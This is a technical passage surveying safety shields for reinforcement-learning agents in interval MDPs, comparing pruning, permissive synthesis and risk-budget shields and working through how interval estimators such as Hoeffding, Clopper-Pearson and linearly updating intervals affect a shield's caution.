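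The result is much better than the guarantee. Ten low orbits take about 15 hours, or at least 900 decisions, and a 5% risk in every two-minute window would destroy practically all the satellites in that time. When Reed and Lahijanian required safety at all times, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect that six variables describe the satellite too coarsely, since the model includes how fast its reaction wheels spin but not in which direction. They also note that more evidence is needed on how such shields interact with trained agents, because the satellites acted at random.

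### The largest set of safe actions

Pruning produces one safe set of actions for each state, but there may be others. At the two roads, the designer could instead permit the street at the first road and require the footbridge at the second, which also limits the risk to 3%. Both shields are maximal, meaning that adding the missing action to either would push the risk above 5%.

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, search for the best such set directly. A multi-strategy is a rule that permits one or more actions in each state. It's robust if every policy that follows it meets the specification under all probabilities within the intervals, and maximally permissive if no larger multi-strategy is also robust. Their mixed-integer linear program maximises the number of permitted state-action pairs. For the two roads, it could return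 either shield, because each permits three of the four pairs.

In one example, a robot must reach a goal with a probability of at least 65%. A fast action gets there directly with probability $0.78 \pm \varepsilon$. A medium action is safer each time but must succeed twice. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the program permits only the fast action, which has a worst-case success probability of 0.68. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, or if the requirement drops to 60%, it permits both. Wide intervals reduce the medium action's worst-case success probability more because the adversary can lower the probability at each of the two steps.

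The share of actions that a shield permits is a rough measure of the freedom it leaves the agent. In a model of a semi-autonomous vehicle, Huynh and colleagues report that their shields permit about 97% of all actions, but only about a third of those in reachable states where the vehicle has a real choice. This measure also gives every action equal weight, although very few may matter to the agent.

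Both this method and pruning fix the permitted actions for each state in advance, so the shield permits the same actions at the second road whether or not the robot used the footbridge at the first.

### A budget for risk

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues starts each episode with a risk budget equal to the limit $p$. When the agent chooses an action, it also decides how much budget $v(s')$ it will have in each possible next state. With a current budget of $y$, the shield accepts the choice if

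$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(s')\le v(s')\le 1 .$$

The average budget in the next step must not exceed the current budget, even under the worst probabilities, and each state must receive at least enough for the safest behaviour from there. A violation always uses a budget of 1. If the agent picks its action at random, the shield applies the limit to the average over the possible actions.

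At the two roads, the robot starts with a budget of 0.05. If it takes the footbridge, it keeps all of it and may take the street at the second road. If it takes the street first, it has to set aside 0.03 for a possible crash. Its budget $v$ on the far side must satisfy

$$0.03\times 1+0.97\,v\le 0.05,$$

so $v$ can be at most about 0.0206. The second street crossing would need 0.03, which is too much, but the robot can toss a biased coin and take the street with a probability of up to 0.0206/0.03, or about 69%. The total worst-case risk is then exactly 5%. The budget falls by the expert's worst case of 3%, even if the true crash risk is only 1%.

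By the soundness theorem, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the probability of a violation within the limit, for any transition probabilities within the bounds. Under the budget rule, the budget can't rise on average and a violation uses a budget of 1, so the probability of a violation is at most the starting budget. The agent always has a permitted choice, because it can take the safest action and give each next state the minimum budget. Such a shield exists only if the safest policy meets the limit from the start in the worst case, which may be impossible when the intervals are very wide.

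The optimality theorem concerns what the shield costs the agent. For every policy that is safe under all the probabilities in the model, some policy that obeys the shield earns at least as much reward, provided that the program has calculated $\beta$ exactly. If $\beta$ is slightly too high, the loss is at most $2B\varepsilon$, where $B$ bounds the size of the total reward and

$$\varepsilon=\frac{e}{e+p-\beta(s_0)} .$$

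Here $e$ is the largest error in $\beta$ and $s_0$ is the initial state. With an error of 0.001 and a gap of 0.04 between the limit and the safest policy's risk, the loss is at most 5% of $B$. If the gap is also only 0.001, the bound rises to $B$ and is of little use. A designer therefore needs to calculate $\beta$ very accurately when the limit is barely achievable.

The theorem compares the shield with policies that are safe in every MDP the intervals allow, not with those that are safe only in the true MDP. It shows that a good policy exists under the shield but does not guarantee that training will find it. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues chose the budgets with a heuristic, and the shields met the required safety level.

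### Maximal or overly conservative?

Reed and Lahijanian claim that pruning keeps the maximal set of safe policies, and Huynh and colleagues call the result "inclusion-maximal". Hamel-De le Court and colleagues judged the one earlier interval shield they knew of to be overly conservative. They may have meant different work, since the method they describe gradually expands the permitted actions, whereas pruning removes them. Their objection applies to pruning either way, because they compare shields with a larger class of policies.

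A rule that fixes a set of actions for each state is "maximal" if no action can be added. The budget shield is optimal compared with all safe policies, including those that randomise and use memory. The pruned shield lets the robot take the street once, while the budget shield lets it take the street about 1.7 times on average. Most of this gain comes from randomising. A robot with no memory that takes the street with 84% probability at each road also has a worst-case risk of 5%, but no list of permitted actions can express that rule, because a list that includes the street at both roads lets the robot take it every time.

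Pruning limits the risk measured from every state, while Huynh and colleagues and the budget shield limit the risk measured from the start of the episode. Suppose a robot enters a certain yard in at most 1% of its missions, and one action there has a 30% crash risk. That action adds at most 0.3 percentage points to the risk of a mission, but pruning still removes it. Some designers may prefer this, since a robot that has reached the yard would face the full 30%.

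The claim of maximality is also false, even by Reed and Lahijanian's own definition, for the algorithm as they print it. For example, suppose a robot can turn back or enter a tunnel, with a 2% crash risk on entering. Inside, it can stop safely or drive on, which has a 4% crash risk and leads to a ramp with another 3%. The limit is 5%. After one round of the algorithm, the calculated risk of driving on is 4%. The next round includes the ramp, which raises that figure to 6.9%, but it still uses the old 4% to assess entering, which gives $0.02+0.98\times0.04=5.9\%$. The algorithm therefore removes both driving on and entering. Once driving on is forbidden, entering carries only a 2% risk, but it stays forbidden because the algorithm never restores an action.

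This flaw doesn't affect safety, and a designer could repair it by retesting each removed action at the end and restoring it if the limit still holds. The repaired shield would be maximal among fixed sets of actions that meet the limit in every state, but it would still be more conservative than the budget shield.

### Why no ordinary shield can be both safe and fully permissive

When the limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state is zero, a shield can check each decision separately. If every permitted action leads only to states from which the agent can stay safe, the agent never reaches an unsafe state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking decisions separately is not enough for any limit strictly between 0 and 1. For each such limit, there is a five-state MDP in which no shield can both keep all agents within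 the limit and leave all safe agents unrestricted.

Their proof uses an example in which a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room has a safe action and a risky one that always causes a violation, and the probability of a violation must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms stays within this limit, while an agent that takes it in both always causes a violation. When an agent takes the risky action in the left room, the shield has no information about what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with a safe agent. To avoid interfering with either safe agent, it has to allow the risky action in both rooms, which also allows the third agent to cause a violation every time.

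The probability of a violation depends on what the agent would do in every possible continuation of an episode, but only one continuation takes place. A threshold shield therefore assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible everywhere else, while pruning assumes that it behaves as riskily as permitted.

This result is consistent with the optimality theorem for the budget shield because the two concern different kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a rule that receives the history and the agent's current choice. The budget shield also requires the agent to divide its budget before the coin falls. An agent that wants to take the risky action on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. Another agent can do the reverse. No agent can assign 1 to both rooms, so the budget shield allows both safe agents and stops the unsafe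 one. The drawback is that the learning algorithm has to handle an additional decision at every step.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises for designers who don't want to change the agent in this way. They call two of them optimistic and pessimistic, referring to how the agent would have behaved had events gone differently, not to uncertain probabilities. The optimistic shield would allow the risky action in both rooms, so it never blocks a safe agent but doesn't guarantee the limit. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit but would allow the action in neither room. In their experiments, it permitted the same actions as a shield that accepts no risk.

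Some shields fall between these two and allow the risky action in only one room. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. They build towards a saturated shield from records of the agent's behaviour, adding each recorded choice if even the riskiest agent the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the records. If the left room comes first, the shield permits the risky action there and must refuse it in the right room.

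The same method can run during training, but the program must wait until an episode ends before it extends the shield. If it extended the shield immediately, the agent would get permission for the risky action as soon as it requested it, whether the coin had sent it to the left room or the right. Each version of the shield would be safe by itself, but the agent would always cause a violation.

Heck and colleagues assume a fully known MDP, so a designer who starts from intervals would have to replace the safety calculations in their method with worst-case ones. Their experiments still show that checking single decisions can fail to limit the risk over an episode. In a power-management task, an agent that ignored safety caused a violation in 47.9% of episodes. An additive version of the relative rule from Jansen and colleagues left this figure unchanged at limits of 1%, 5% and 20%, because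 it allowed every action. With a limit of 5%, the shield built from records reduced the figure to 5.0% and still allowed 84.8% of the agent's choices, compared with 77.1% for a shield that permitted no risk.

They also compared their shields with versions without memory, which ignore the history. With a limit of 20% and a drone that ignored safety, the shield with memory allowed 65.6% of the choices, and the one without memory allowed 23.9%. In the power-management task with the same limit, the shield without memory allowed slightly more choices (92.4% against 90.8%) because it can apply what it has recorded about a state to every later visit.

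## How much freedom do wide initial intervals cost?

Even if the true probabilities lie within the bounds, a robust shield blocks some actions that the oracle shield would allow. Wider intervals generally lead it to block more actions, but the same width can barely reduce the reward in one task and halve it in another, depending largely on how many risky steps the mission contains. Intervals estimated from data also have to be wider in a large model, because the designer divides the allowed error among all the transitions.

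### Small overestimates over many steps

Suppose the delivery robot has to get past ten roads. At each one it can cross at street level or take a slow, risk-free footbridge, and the designer accepts a 5% crash risk for the whole trip. The true risk of a street crossing is 0.4%. Crossing all ten roads at street level therefore has a risk of

$$1-0.996^{10}=3.9\%,$$

which is within the limit. An expert who doesn't know the true figure puts the risk of a crossing at no more than 1%. The worst case for the trip is then $1-0.99^{10}=9.6\%$, so a shield that limits the risk of the whole trip blocks a safe plan. It allows five street crossings, with a worst-case risk of 4.9%. A budget shield, which tracks the remaining risk, also allows a sixth with a probability of about 10%.

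The expert was wrong by only 0.6 percentage points, but the robot lost about half of its street crossings. The shield would permit all ten only if the upper bound were 0.51% or lower. For small risks, the worst-case risk of a trip is roughly the number of crossings times the upper bound, so the ratio between the upper bound and the true risk matters more than the width of the interval. An upper bound of 1% restricts the robot little more than necessary if the true risk is 0.9%, but far more than necessary if it is 0.1%.

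The lower end of the crash interval has no effect on this calculation. The ranges [0.0001, 0.01] and [0.004, 0.01] produce the same robust shield, although the first is wider. If an action has more than two outcomes, the lower bounds of the harmless ones also matter, because they limit how much probability is left for the crash. An expert with little time should concentrate on the upper end of the crash interval and, where they matter, the lower bounds of the harmless outcomes.

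A threshold shield allows every street crossing under either estimate, because it computes the risk as if the robot used footbridges from then on. Accumulated risk affects the shield only when the robot has no risk-free alternative. If there are no footbridges and the specification requires the robot to get past all ten roads, the worst-case risk at the first road is 9.6% and no action meets the limit. The shield can certify a crossing only from the sixth road onwards, when at most five crossings remain.

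### Why the better action can be blocked first

Wide intervals can also change which action looks safest. The navigation example of Huynh and colleagues, with its direct fast action and its two-step medium action, shows how. If both medium steps have the same best estimate, the outcomes reported earlier are possible only if that estimate lies between about 0.875 and 0.906. With a value of 0.9, the worst cases are as follows:

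| $\varepsilon$ | Fast: $0.78-\varepsilon$ | Medium: $(0.9-\varepsilon)^2$ | Permitted at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.81 | Both |
| 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.72 | Both |
| 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.64 | Fast only |
| 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.56 | Neither |

The medium action is better under the best estimates, with a success probability of 81% against 78% for the fast action. But widening the intervals by a small $\varepsilon$ lowers the worst-case success probability by $\varepsilon$ for the fast action and by about $1.8\varepsilon$ for the medium action. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.04, the fast action has the better worst case. The shield blocks the medium action when $\varepsilon$ reaches about 0.094, but doesn't block the fast action until $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.13.

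Between those two values, the shield forces the robot to take the action that is more likely to fail, if the best estimates are right. The restriction then reduces actual safety as well as reward. The effect grows with the number of steps. If a plan needs ten successes, each with probability 0.99, its worst-case probability of success falls by about $9\varepsilon$. Equally wide intervals on every transition therefore favour plans with one riskier step over plans with many safer ones.

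The share of all actions that a shield permits doesn't measure how much freedom the agent keeps. Huynh and colleagues computed each of their benchmark shields with two equivalent formulations of the optimisation problem. Both formulations permitted the same share of all actions, but often different shares in the reachable states where the agent has a real choice. In the largest obstacle-navigation model, one shield permitted 50.0% of the actions in those states and the other 67.4%. Across all the benchmarks, this share ranged from about 32% to 99.9%. Huynh and colleagues varied the size of the models and not the width of the intervals, so these figures can't show how much freedom the agent loses at a given width.

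### Dividing the allowed error

Intervals estimated from data can miss the true probability. If the designer wants 95% confidence that every interval in the model contains the true value, the usual method divides the allowed 5% chance of error equally among the transitions. This works because the chance that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual chances. In a model with a million transitions, each interval can have at most a 0.00000005 probability of missing.

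The price of this depends on the statistical formula. Galesloot and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds the same margin to every estimate with the same number of samples:

$$\text{margin}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples and $\delta$ is the allowed error for the interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which follow from the exact distribution of the counts and are much tighter for rare events. Suppose a program records four crashes in 1,000 crossings. The two formulas give these upper bounds for the crash risk:

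| Formula | All 5% for this interval | 5% divided among a million |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.0% | 2.7% |

Dividing the allowed error among the transitions roughly doubles or triples the upper bound here, while the choice of formula changes it by a factor of more than three. The effect of the division grows slowly with model size because the bound depends on the logarithm of the allowed error. With Hoeffding's inequality, a million transitions require about 4.7 times as many samples per action as a single transition for the same margin, and a billion require about 6.6 times as many. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that tighter intervals may be possible and say they chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

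The same arithmetic applies to experts who attach a confidence to their ranges. To be 95% confident that all fifty ranges are correct, they need 99.9% confidence in each one, and most people would have to widen their ranges considerably to claim that.

An interval model can also make a shield more cautious because it ignores any parameters that transitions share and lets the probabilities change at every step. By Iyengar's result, letting the probabilities change adds no caution in a fully observed model without a time limit, but it can when the agent has unreliable sensors. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) describes a way to estimate this added caution for intervals on sensor readings. The method compares the beliefs an agent could form if the sensor's error rates could change at every step with those it could form if the rates stayed fixed. The difference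 indicates how much of the shield's caution guards against changes that may never happen.

### An experiment with different sample sizes

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested how a shield's caution changes as data narrow its intervals. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair from a simulator, built an interval model with an overall confidence of 95%, and trained an agent under the resulting budget shield. They tested one version of the shield that was given the graph and another with the graph inferred from the data and a known smallest transition probability. For comparison, they trained agents under a shield built from the true MDP and under one that treated the observed frequencies as exact.

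The experiments used three environments, each in two variants. In the media-streaming task, the agent uses a slow or a fast action to fill a buffer and loses reward whenever the buffer is empty. In the basic variant, it may use the fast action at most 50 times in 100 steps. This count doesn't depend on chance, so wide intervals can't reduce the agent's freedom in this variant if the shield knows the graph.

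In the other variant, a danger level must stay at or below 20 with a probability of at least 50%. The slow action lowers the level by one with probability 0.5 and raises it by one with probability 0.4, so the level falls by 0.1 per step on average. If the intervals are wide enough to shift ten percentage points from falling to rising, the same action raises the level by 0.1 per step on average. Over an episode of 100 steps, that adds ten levels, half the limit, even if the agent never uses the fast action. By the paper's formula, the intervals are still this wide after about 500 samples for each state and action.

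The second environment is a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, where the agent slips in 10% of its moves. In the basic variant, it must avoid the bombs with at least 50% probability. In the other, it may step on a bomb but must then, with at least 99% probability, reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. The third environment is a Pac-Man maze with one ghost and a 5% limit on the probability of being caught. Its variant, Pacman Slippery, adds random slips and raises the limit to 50%.

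Even with this generous limit, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues could not construct a shield for Pacman Slippery from small samples. The intervals were so wide that the safest possible behaviour had a worst-case risk above 50%. The method then provides no shield under which the agent could start to learn, rather than a more restrictive one. The version that had to infer the graph also needed a minimum number of samples in every environment.

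Agents met the required safety level wherever a robust shield existed. With few samples, they were far safer than required and earned less reward. As the sample grew, their rewards approached those under the shield built from the true MDP. The shield based on observed frequencies often allowed high rewards, notably in Pacman, but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. Some of its reward advantage over the robust shields was therefore unavailable to any agent that met the requirement.

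The evaluation is too small to verify the stricter limits of 5% and 1%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used three random seeds with 15 evaluation episodes each. Even if all 45 episodes are safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 6.4%. For the robust shields, the soundness theorem is better evidence of safety than these episodes. No such theorem covers how much reward the agent will recover through training, so the small number of seeds is a greater weakness for the reward results.

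The samples were also easy to collect because they were simulated. The basic grid has 1,125 state-action pairs, and sampling each one 20,000 times takes 22.5 million steps before training starts. A physical robot could rarely collect that many samples, and it would have to take the dangerous actions as often as the harmless ones.

### The bound on lost reward

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove a bound on how much reward their shield can cost compared with the best safe policy in the true MDP. This differs from the optimality theorem described earlier, which considers only policies that are safe under all the probabilities in the model. When rewards are not discounted over time, the loss is at most

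$$2B\left(\varepsilon_\beta+\frac{\eta H}{m+\eta H}\right).$$

$B$ bounds the size of the total reward, and $\varepsilon_\beta$ is the loss from calculating the worst-case risk inexactly, as before. The fraction is the loss from not knowing the true probabilities. In it, $\eta$ is the largest amount of probability by which any distribution in the model differs from the true one. $H$ bounds the expected number of steps until an episode either has violated the specification or can no longer violate it. The margin $m$ is the permitted risk minus the worst-case risk of a very cautious policy.

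The proof starts with a policy that is safe in the true MDP but may not be safe in the whole model. At each step, the model's worst case can differ from the truth with a probability of at most $\eta$, so over $H$ steps the risk rises by at most $\eta H$. To bring it back within the limit, the agent tosses a biased coin at the start of the episode. With probability $r$ it follows the cautious policy, which leaves $m$ of the permitted risk unused, and otherwise it follows the original one. The average risk stays within the limit if the excess is balanced by the unused part:

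$$(1-r)\,\eta H=r\,m,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=\frac{\eta H}{m+\eta H}.$$

The agent gives up reward only in the episodes in which the coin selects the cautious policy.

For the ten roads, $\eta$ is 0.006, $H$ is 10 and $m$ is 0.05, since the footbridges carry no risk. This gives $r=55\%$ and a possible loss of $1.09B$. If the robot earns one point for each street crossing, $B$ is 10 and the bound allows a loss of 10.9 points, although the robot can earn at most 10 and actually loses about 4.7. The calculation describes the mechanism well, but the bound is too loose to be useful even in this small example.

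The guarantee becomes much weaker if nobody knows a good value for $H$. The paper's general formula for it is $N/p^N$, where $N$ is the number of states in the combined model and $p$ is the smallest transition probability. For the grid with bombs, where each wrong direction has a probability of 0.025, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits. The fraction is then practically 1 for any realistic sample, and the theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most $2B$, a bound that holds for any two policies.

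A second version of the bound, for discounted rewards, does not depend on $H$. The agent follows the original policy for $T$ steps and then switches to the safest one. A later switch preserves more reward but gives the model's errors more time to accumulate, so the theorem uses the $T$ that best balances the two. Suppose future rewards lose 5% of their value per step, the margin is 0.04 and there are no other errors. In a model with about 13,000 transitions, $\eta$ may be about 0.016 after 20,000 samples per action, which makes the bound 98% of the largest possible difference between two policies. The bound falls to 63% at $\eta=0.001$, which requires about five million samples per action, and to 18% at $\eta=0.0001$, which requires about 500 million.

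Both versions prove that the loss disappears as the intervals narrow around the true values, provided that the safest policy has some margin. A designer can't use either to predict how large the loss will be for a given set of intervals, partly because $\eta$ comes from the least certain action in the whole model, even if the agent never needs that action.

### Shields from small datasets

Galesloot and colleagues studied agents that can't collect new data. In safe policy improvement, a program receives a fixed dataset recorded under an existing policy, the baseline, and searches for a policy that, with high probability, performs better. They tested two such methods, SPIBB and DUIPI. SPIBB keeps the baseline's behaviour wherever the dataset contains too few examples of an action, which in these experiments meant no more than three or seven. DUIPI lowers the estimated value of actions whose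 outcomes are uncertain. The shielded versions of both can choose only actions that a robust threshold shield permits. Where the baseline would take a forbidden action, the program divides that action's probability equally among the permitted ones.

The four benchmarks were randomly generated MDPs with 50 states and five traps, a boat on a river above a waterfall (Wet Chicken), an icy 8-by-8 grid with holes (Frozen Lake), and a Pac-Man maze with two ghosts and 117,649 states. The safety threshold was 1% for Pac-Man and 20% for the others. For each dataset size, Galesloot and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times and reported the average reward and the average of the ten worst runs.

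With small datasets, the shielded methods generally did better on both measures, and the improvement was larger in the worst runs. In Pac-Man, the average of the ten worst shielded runs was better than the average of all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. With large datasets, shielded and unshielded methods usually reached similar rewards, but the shielded ones needed less data to do so.

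In Frozen Lake, the shielded methods learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but never reached the goal, so their reward was just above zero. The unshielded methods didn't reach the goal either, and they sometimes fell into holes. The shield took away freedom that the agent didn't yet have enough data to use well. In these benchmarks, a robust shield's caution therefore sacrificed the least performance when the intervals were widest, because an unshielded agent knew equally little and had no protection.

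Part of the shielded methods' advantage may come from knowing the graph of the MDP, which safe policy improvement doesn't always require. Galesloot and colleagues also didn't include an oracle shield or a shield based on observed frequencies, so we can't separate the benefit of having any shield from the loss caused by its wide intervals.

### When everything looks equally dangerous

Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval widths in these experiments. Frozen Lake has up to 768 transitions, and the allowed error for the whole model was 10%. An action that appears five times in the dataset then has a margin of 0.98, so its intervals exclude almost nothing. A margin of 0.1 requires about 480 appearances. In the Pac-Man maze, which has millions of transitions, a margin of 0.01 requires more than 80,000 appearances of the same action in the same state.

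With a threshold of 1%, few actions in that maze can have met the requirement, so the shield must have used its fallback rule for many of the decisions. This rule permits every action nearly as safe as the safest one, and it can restore freedom that wide intervals take away. Suppose the robot must choose between two crossings and nothing is known about either. Both have a worst-case safety probability of practically zero, so they are equally safe by this measure and the shield permits both. If data later raise the worst-case values to 0.90 and 0.70, both still miss a requirement of 0.95, and with a fallback margin of 0.05 the shield permits only the better one.

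Under this rule, a shield can permit many actions because its intervals are wide, and narrowing them can reduce the agent's freedom. That freedom comes without the safety guarantee, so a count of permitted actions can be misleading, including for the shields that Brorholt and colleagues update during training. The fallback margin matters a great deal here. Galesloot and colleagues give the margin for Wet Chicken as 0.05 in the main text and 0.5 in the appendix, and the larger value would permit almost any action whenever the threshold is out of reach.

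More data can also lower the reward. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline performed worse with larger datasets because Galesloot and colleagues had chosen thresholds that worked well for small datasets and kept them fixed. As the intervals narrowed, more actions met the threshold, and the baseline, which was partly random, began to take some of the riskier ones. The wide intervals had provided an extra safety margin. A designer who starts with wide expert ranges and expects them to narrow should therefore set the threshold at the acceptable risk, not at a level that happens to give good behaviour at the start.

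### What a narrower starting range is worth

The experiments vary the number of samples, not the quality of an expert's estimates, so any claim about the value of narrower starting intervals is an inference from them. Part of that claim follows without experiments. If one set of intervals lies inside another, it allows fewer possible transition probabilities, so no action's worst-case safety probability can fall. A threshold shield without a fallback rule then permits every action it permitted before, and perhaps more. The theorems on lost reward also hold for intervals from any source, as long as the intervals contain the true values.

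An expert's range can be expressed as the number of samples it replaces. For a crash risk of 0.4%, the Clopper-Pearson formula needs about 1,000 crossings to bring the upper bound down to 1% if the whole 5% error is assigned to that interval, and roughly 6,000 if the error is divided among a million transitions. The robot doesn't need those crossings if an expert can justify the 1% limit from other evidence. This comparison covers only one transition and doesn't measure the reward that the agent would gain.

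Under a threshold shield, narrowing an interval gives the agent more freedom only when the upper bound on risk crosses the limit. With a limit of 5%, lowering the upper bound for a one-step crash risk from 10% to 6% changes nothing, while lowering it from 6% to 4% permits the action. A budget shield responds more gradually, since every reduction in the worst-case risk leaves more of the budget for later. Under either shield, the width of many intervals will have no effect, because the agent doesn't need the action or because the action is clearly safe or unsafe anyway.

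A designer using a threshold shield can find some of these cases before asking an expert. The designer computes the shield twice, first with the worst probabilities for every action, then with the most favourable probabilities for one action and the worst for all others. Any correct range for the varied action gives safety probabilities between the two results. If both shields permit the same actions, and every state has an action that meets the threshold, no estimate for the varied action alone can change the shield.

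## How do the intervals narrow as data arrive?

For each action in each state, a program counts how often the agent has taken that action ($N$) and how often a given outcome followed ($k$). Shielding papers turn these counts into intervals in three ways. Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper-Pearson method give intervals with a stated confidence. Linearly updating intervals (LUI) have no stated confidence, but LUI is the only one of the three methods that can start from an expert's range.

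The delivery robot is a test case for all three. Suppose 1% of its recorded crossings ended in a crash, the safety threshold is 5%, and the designer wants 95% confidence for this one transition. A robust shield permits crossing once the upper bound on the crash risk falls to 5%.

### Hoeffding's inequality

By Hoeffding's inequality, the frequency observed in $N$ independent trials differs from the true probability $p$ by $\eta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2N\eta^2}$. Setting this bound equal to the allowed error probability $\delta$ gives the interval's half-width, $\eta=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, which is the margin used earlier.

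The robot needs a half-width of 0.04, because its observed risk is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.05. With $\delta=0.05$, reaching that half-width takes 1,153 crossings. Halving the half-width takes four times as many crossings.

The count is high because the inequality has to hold for every value of $p$, including 0.5, where frequencies vary most. At $p = 0.5$, a single trial has a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for a crash risk of 1%.

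Galesloot and colleagues divide the allowed error among the transitions. With a million transitions, the robot needs 5,471 crossings. Dividing the half-width instead would be a mistake, because the intervals would become narrower as the model grew.

The papers also centre the interval on a smoothed estimate rather than the raw frequency. The smoothing adds imaginary observations of every outcome. Suilen and colleagues chose a weight that makes the estimate for a two-outcome action $(k+9)/(N+18)$. This raises the estimate of a rare crash risk, so the robot needs about 1,560 crossings instead of 1,153. Hoeffding's inequality covers only the raw frequency, so the stated confidence is not fully proven when samples are few.

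### Clopper-Pearson intervals

In the Clopper-Pearson method, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, the upper bound $u$ is the crash risk at which $k$ or fewer crashes in $N$ crossings would have a probability of only $\delta/2$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}u^i(1-u)^{N-i}=\frac{\delta}{2}.$$

The lower bound comes from the same condition for $k$ or more crashes. If no crash has occurred, the equation for the upper bound reduces to $(1-u)^N=\delta/2$, and $u$ falls below 5% after 72 crossings. The robot needs 110 crossings to reach the same bound with one crash, and 142 with two. If the true risk is 1%, slightly under half of robots would complete the first 72 crossings without a crash.

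Clopper-Pearson intervals lose much of their advantage over Hoeffding's inequality for probabilities near 0.5, where they are only about 28% narrower in large samples.

Only the upper bound matters for a crossing with two outcomes, so the designer could assign the whole 5% error to it. This would reduce the required number of crossings to 59 if there are no crashes and 93 if there is one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues split the error evenly between the upper and lower bounds.

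### Linearly updating intervals

LUI treats an expert's bound as if it came from earlier observations. When the observed frequencies lie within the prior intervals, the new bounds are weighted averages of the old ones and the data:

$$l'=\frac{n\,l+k}{n+N},\qquad u'=\frac{n\,u+k}{n+N}.$$

Here $n$ is the upper end of the prior strength. An upper bound of 0.10 with a strength of 10 counts as ten imaginary crossings with one crash. If the frequencies conflict with the prior, the rule uses the lower end of the strength instead, which gives the data more weight.

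After the update, the strength is $n+N$. As long as the data agree with the intervals, the program gets the same result whether it processes 1,000 crossings at once or in ten batches. But it must combine the updated interval with only the new counts, or the original prior with all the counts so far. Adding all the counts to an updated interval would count the early crossings twice.

For an observed frequency $f$ below the threshold $\theta$, the upper bound reaches the threshold when

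$$N\ge\frac{n\,(u-\theta)}{\theta-f}.$$

The robot needs 238 crossings if it starts from the uninformed default interval with a strength of 10. If it starts from an expert's range of [0.001, 0.10], it needs 13 crossings with a strength of 10 and 125 with a strength of 100.

These LUI counts assume that the observed frequency equals the true risk, which is impossible after 13 crossings because 1% of 13 is 0.13 crashes. In an actual run with a strength of exactly 10, the robot would get permission after ten crossings without a crash, or after 30 crossings with one crash.

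### How much evidence stands behind each count

The rules need very different numbers of crossings partly because they require different amounts of evidence. Suppose, for example, that the true crash risk is 6%, which is within the expert's range but above the designer's limit. The last column gives the probability that the shield would still permit crossing after the stated number of crossings.

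| Rule | Crossings needed | Wrong permission at a true risk of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 1,153 | practically 0 |
| Clopper-Pearson, one crash | 110 | 0.9% |
| Clopper-Pearson, no crash | 72 | 1.2% |
| LUI, default interval, strength 10 | 238 | 0.005% |
| LUI, expert range, strength 10 | 13 | 45% |
| LUI, expert range, strength 100 | 125 | 0.4% |

With the expert's range and a strength of 10, almost half of the robots with an unacceptable risk would get permission, because 13 crossings without a crash are common even at a 6% crash risk. A strength of 100 gives results close to Clopper-Pearson in this example. The default interval is very cautious at first because it in effect adds ten imaginary crashes to the record.

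This caution fades as data accumulate. Under LUI, the distance between the upper bound and the observed frequency shrinks roughly as $1/N$, while the typical error of the frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt N$, so the interval eventually becomes narrower than the random error in the data. For a true risk of 1% and the default interval with strength 10, the upper bound is almost never below the true risk after 1,000 crossings, but it is in about 17% of cases after 10,000 crossings and 38% after 100,000.

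After 10,000 crossings, the errors are usually less than a tenth of a percentage point, so they hardly matter at a 5% threshold. They could matter if the true risk is very close to the threshold, or if small errors add up over a mission with many risky steps. Suilen and colleagues state that LUI converges to the true probability with unlimited data. These figures are compatible with that, because intervals can converge to a value without containing it.

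### The 2022 comparison of estimators

Suilen and colleagues proposed LUI for learning MDPs in 2022, before anyone had used it in a shield. They compared it with PAC intervals from Hoeffding's inequality, with smoothed point estimates, and with intervals from UCRL2, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that explores by favouring actions whose outcomes are still uncertain. For all four, the program explored with an optimistic policy, updated the model whenever the count for some action or transition had doubled, and then computed a new robust policy. (For the point estimates, this was simply the best policy for the estimated model.)

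Each experiment was repeated 100 times in six environments: the slippery grid, an aircraft avoiding a collision, a choice between 99 actions with different success rates, a chain of 30 states in which a failed step returns the agent to the start, and two versions of a betting game, one with an 80% chance of winning each bet and the other with a 20% chance.

LUI was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment, although PAC intervals did about as well in the chain and the grid. In the chain, both methods chose wrong actions around the fifth run through the environment and recovered within about 100 runs. UCRL2 made a similar mistake around the thousandth run and recovered only after 100,000 runs. In the unfavourable betting game, the best policy is not to bet, and a robust policy follows it from the start. The policy based on point estimates did worse because its early estimates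 were bad, and it needed almost 10,000 runs to recover.

Suilen and colleagues also compared the performance each learned model predicted with the policy's performance in the true MDP. Models built from point estimates often overestimated performance, while the three interval methods usually, but not always, underestimated it. This is the more important finding for a shield, which must avoid overestimating safety.

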